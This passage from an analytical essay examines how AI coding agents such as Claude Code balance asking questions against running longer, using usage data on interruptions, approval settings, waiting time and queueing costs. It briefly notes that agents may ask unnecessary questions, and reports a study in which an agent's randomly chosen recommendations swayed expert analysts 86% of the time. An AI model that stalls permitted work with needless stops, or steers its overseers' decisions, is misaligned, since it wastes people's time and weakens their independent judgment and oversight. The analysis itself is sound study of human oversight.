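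The largest group of interruptions, those to supply context or a correction, is some evidence for the reversal argument because it includes cases where an agent carried on without something the user knew. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. If their reasons occurred in the same proportions as in the table, they stopped about 3% of all turns to supply context or a correction, and 1.5% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent might have avoided some of the corrections by asking a good question, but the records don't show how many, or how much work each correction undid.

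Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Anthropic took this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warned that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops.

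These figures don't show whether questions now end more runs than breakdowns do, as the reversal argument requires. The table divides each kind of stop by reason, but it doesn't give the share of turns that ended in a question, a finished job or a crash. It also doesn't separate 30-second turns from hour-long ones, where a reversal should be easiest to see.

### How supervision changes with experience

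New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in how people supervise. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while those who have turned approvals off watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. However, the comparison is partly between different people. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People who use the tool that much may have supervised it differently from the start.

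Agents built by other companies showed a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, so people tend to give up step-by-step control on the jobs where a wrong assumption can spread furthest.

Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 actions would include 0.8 irreversible ones on average, so the low figure is less reassuring for long runs than for single actions. The number would vary widely between runs, because an agent that emails customers takes irreversible actions constantly, while one that edits a copy of some code may never take any.

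Claude made nearly all of these judgments, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules. In Anthropic's checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures of 87% and 67% are upper limits. The findings on turns and interruptions come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before releasing it, but checking an agent's legal or medical work may require as much expertise as doing it.

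### Fewer interventions and better results

The best usage evidence in favor of longer runs comes from Anthropic's records of its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The timing weakens this as an argument against reversal. A success rate that doubled can't have started above 50%, so the agent was still failing at least half of the hardest tasks in August. The reversal argument is about agents that rarely fail, which these figures don't cover.

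A later comparison is more relevant to whether agents leave more damage behind. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's October workforce study, reports that people deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code written by hand. The study compared code that the same person had added in the same month to the same part of the project. This is evidence against large hidden damage from agents' work in general, but it doesn't distinguish long runs from short ones or account for faults that nobody has noticed.

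None of these records can show a reversal directly. To test for one, a company would have to give similar long jobs to agents that ask questions at different rates, then compare how much of the work people accepted.

### The wait for a person

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. This ratio is a poor measure of run length. Park explains that it adds up the hours of helper agents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week.

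The ratio also doesn't measure growth since March, when agents' hours first passed people's. Dominguez (2026) points out in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the March figure counts every agent session, including fully autonomous ones, while the August figure counts only sessions that individual employees directed.

Even so, people couldn't keep up with their agents. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent about 80% of interactive sessions waiting for human input. Halving the agents' working time would therefore shorten a session by about 10%, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40%.

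For much of the wait, agents have probably finished their jobs and are waiting for a person to give them new instructions, not to answer a question. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses almost no computing, so the main drawback is that its work arrives later.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated that, at 250 words a minute, legal and policy staff would need 26 hours a week to read everything their agents wrote. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Answering an agent's question may therefore take far longer than the minute needed to type a reply if someone must first catch up on what the agent has done.

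The share of Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These sessions included writing instructions and plans for agents and building tools to monitor them. An automatic classifier made the estimate from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, so it measures what people used Claude for, not how much of their working week they spent managing agents.

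### Why each extra agent makes questions more expensive

Once one person directs many agents, each question may have to wait behind the others. Suppose an agent works for an hour on average between questions, an answer takes three minutes on average, and the person does nothing but answer. A standard queueing model then gives these waits:

| Agents | Average wait, including the answer | Share of the person's time spent answering |
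|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 minutes | 19% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 46% |
| 20 | 11 minutes | 84% |
| 30 | 31 minutes | 99% |
| 40 | 1 hour | 100% |

Going from 10 agents to 20 roughly doubles the wait, but going from 20 to 40 makes it about five times as long. For someone who also had meetings and other work, the wait would start to grow this steeply with far fewer agents.

Frequent stops increase waiting, as extra agents do. Eight agents that each worked for five minutes between questions would spend 79% of their time waiting, close to the figure at Anthropic. If they worked for an hour between questions, they would wait only 7% of the time. This is a strong practical argument for longer runs, even if every question is a good one.

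Answering also breaks the person's concentration. Fortin, who writes for a company that sells software for managing agents' requests, cites interviews in which IBM researchers found what they called "vibing fatigue" among developers. The researchers blamed it partly on the stream of permission requests and partly on switching between tasks. Interviews can identify this kind of fatigue, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

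Even short interruptions can add up to a large burden. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Three questions an hour, at three minutes each, would take up three of those hours. If the person also needed ten minutes to get back into other work after each question, the total would be 13 hours.

An engineer in the October study complained that agents don't signal which requests are urgent. The engineer compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this to an older paper on automation, in which Gary Klein and colleagues argued that a machine needs a model of what its human partners are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent can't tell when a person is free or whether its question deserves their attention.

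### Cheaper ways to ask

If people can't answer more questions, firms can try to reduce the time each one takes, most simply by grouping them. If getting back into other work takes *f* minutes and each answer takes *a* minutes, then *n* separate questions take *n*(*f* + *a*) minutes, while one message containing all of them takes *f* + *na*. With *f* at ten minutes and *a* at three, grouping four questions cuts the total from 52 minutes to 22.

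Grouping questions works best before the agent starts building, when answers are most useful and the agent has little else to do. Later in a job, holding questions back leaves the agent blocked or guessing. Fortin mentions a developer who reads all the agents' questions in one half-hour session each morning, so an agent that gets stuck at nine o'clock loses most of a day. Fortin advises answering blocking questions as they come and reviewing finished work at one or two fixed times a day.

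Agents can also make their questions quicker to answer. Fortin suggests that they offer two or three options, recommend one and explain the consequences of each. Fortin estimates that a person can answer such a question in ten seconds, but needs ten minutes for one that requires opening several documents.

But a recommendation can influence the answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be favoured, analysts unaffected by the agent's preference would have picked the favoured option at most 50% of the time.

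This changes the rule for asking, which so far has assumed that an answer removes the loss from a wrong guess. If *r* is the chance that the person corrects a wrong guess, asking pays when

p × r × L > c

Suppose an agent's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess would cost $400, and the person it can ask has time worth $80 an hour. An open question that takes the person ten minutes costs $13.33. If the answer is always right, asking saves an expected $40, for a net gain of $26.67. If the agent instead recommends its guess, and the person would accept 86% of wrong guesses, the quicker question costs only 22 cents but saves an expected $5.60. Its net gain is $5.38, about a fifth of the open question's.

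The trial involved judgment calls, on which experts can reasonably differ. People would probably reject a wrong recommendation more often if they already knew the answer, such as which quarters their firm uses. For judgment calls, an agent could list the options without favouring one. If people took a minute to answer and always chose correctly, the net gain would be $38.67.

An agent can also keep working while it waits. Parts of the job that don't depend on the answer carry no extra risk. On the rest, it can continue on its best guess if

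p × W < D

where *W* is the cost of an hour's work that might have to be thrown away and *D* is the cost of an hour's delay. In the earlier example, an hour off track cost $50. If an hour's delay costs $10, the agent should continue on its guess when the chance of error is below 20%, and otherwise wait or work on something else.

Ranking questions by what is at stake helps when nobody has time to answer them all. Suppose five questions arrive in this order and the person can answer only two:

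| Question | *p* | *L* | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the file's name be? | 0.5 | $2 | $1 |
| Should the tests run again? | 0.1 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Which customers should get the email? | 0.2 | $500 | $100 |
| May the agent read this folder? | 0.01 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Which currency do the reports use? | 0.3 | $200 | $60 |

Answering the first two questions to arrive avoids an expected loss of $1.50, while answering the two most important avoids $160. Ranking questions by importance requires the agents to estimate the stakes, and the juice-box complaint suggests that they don't yet do this well. A firm can set a rough order itself by listing actions that always need a person. Fortin's list has messages to outsiders, merging code into the main version, deleting data and spending money.

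Standing instructions can prevent routine questions. Fortin recommends recording everything the agents ask in a day, then permitting in advance whatever is always approved. At Anthropic, the number of written instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. These instructions need upkeep, as do the other documents that agents read. Agents there kept sending one employee requests for company T-shirts and mugs because an old document still named that person, whose job had changed.

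Quicker answers strengthen one part of the reversal argument because they make more questions worth asking. With $400 at stake, cutting the time for an answer from ten minutes to one lowers the chance of error at which asking breaks even from 3.3% to 0.3%. But run-time figures may not show these questions, since an agent that keeps working while it waits can have as long a turn as one that never asked.
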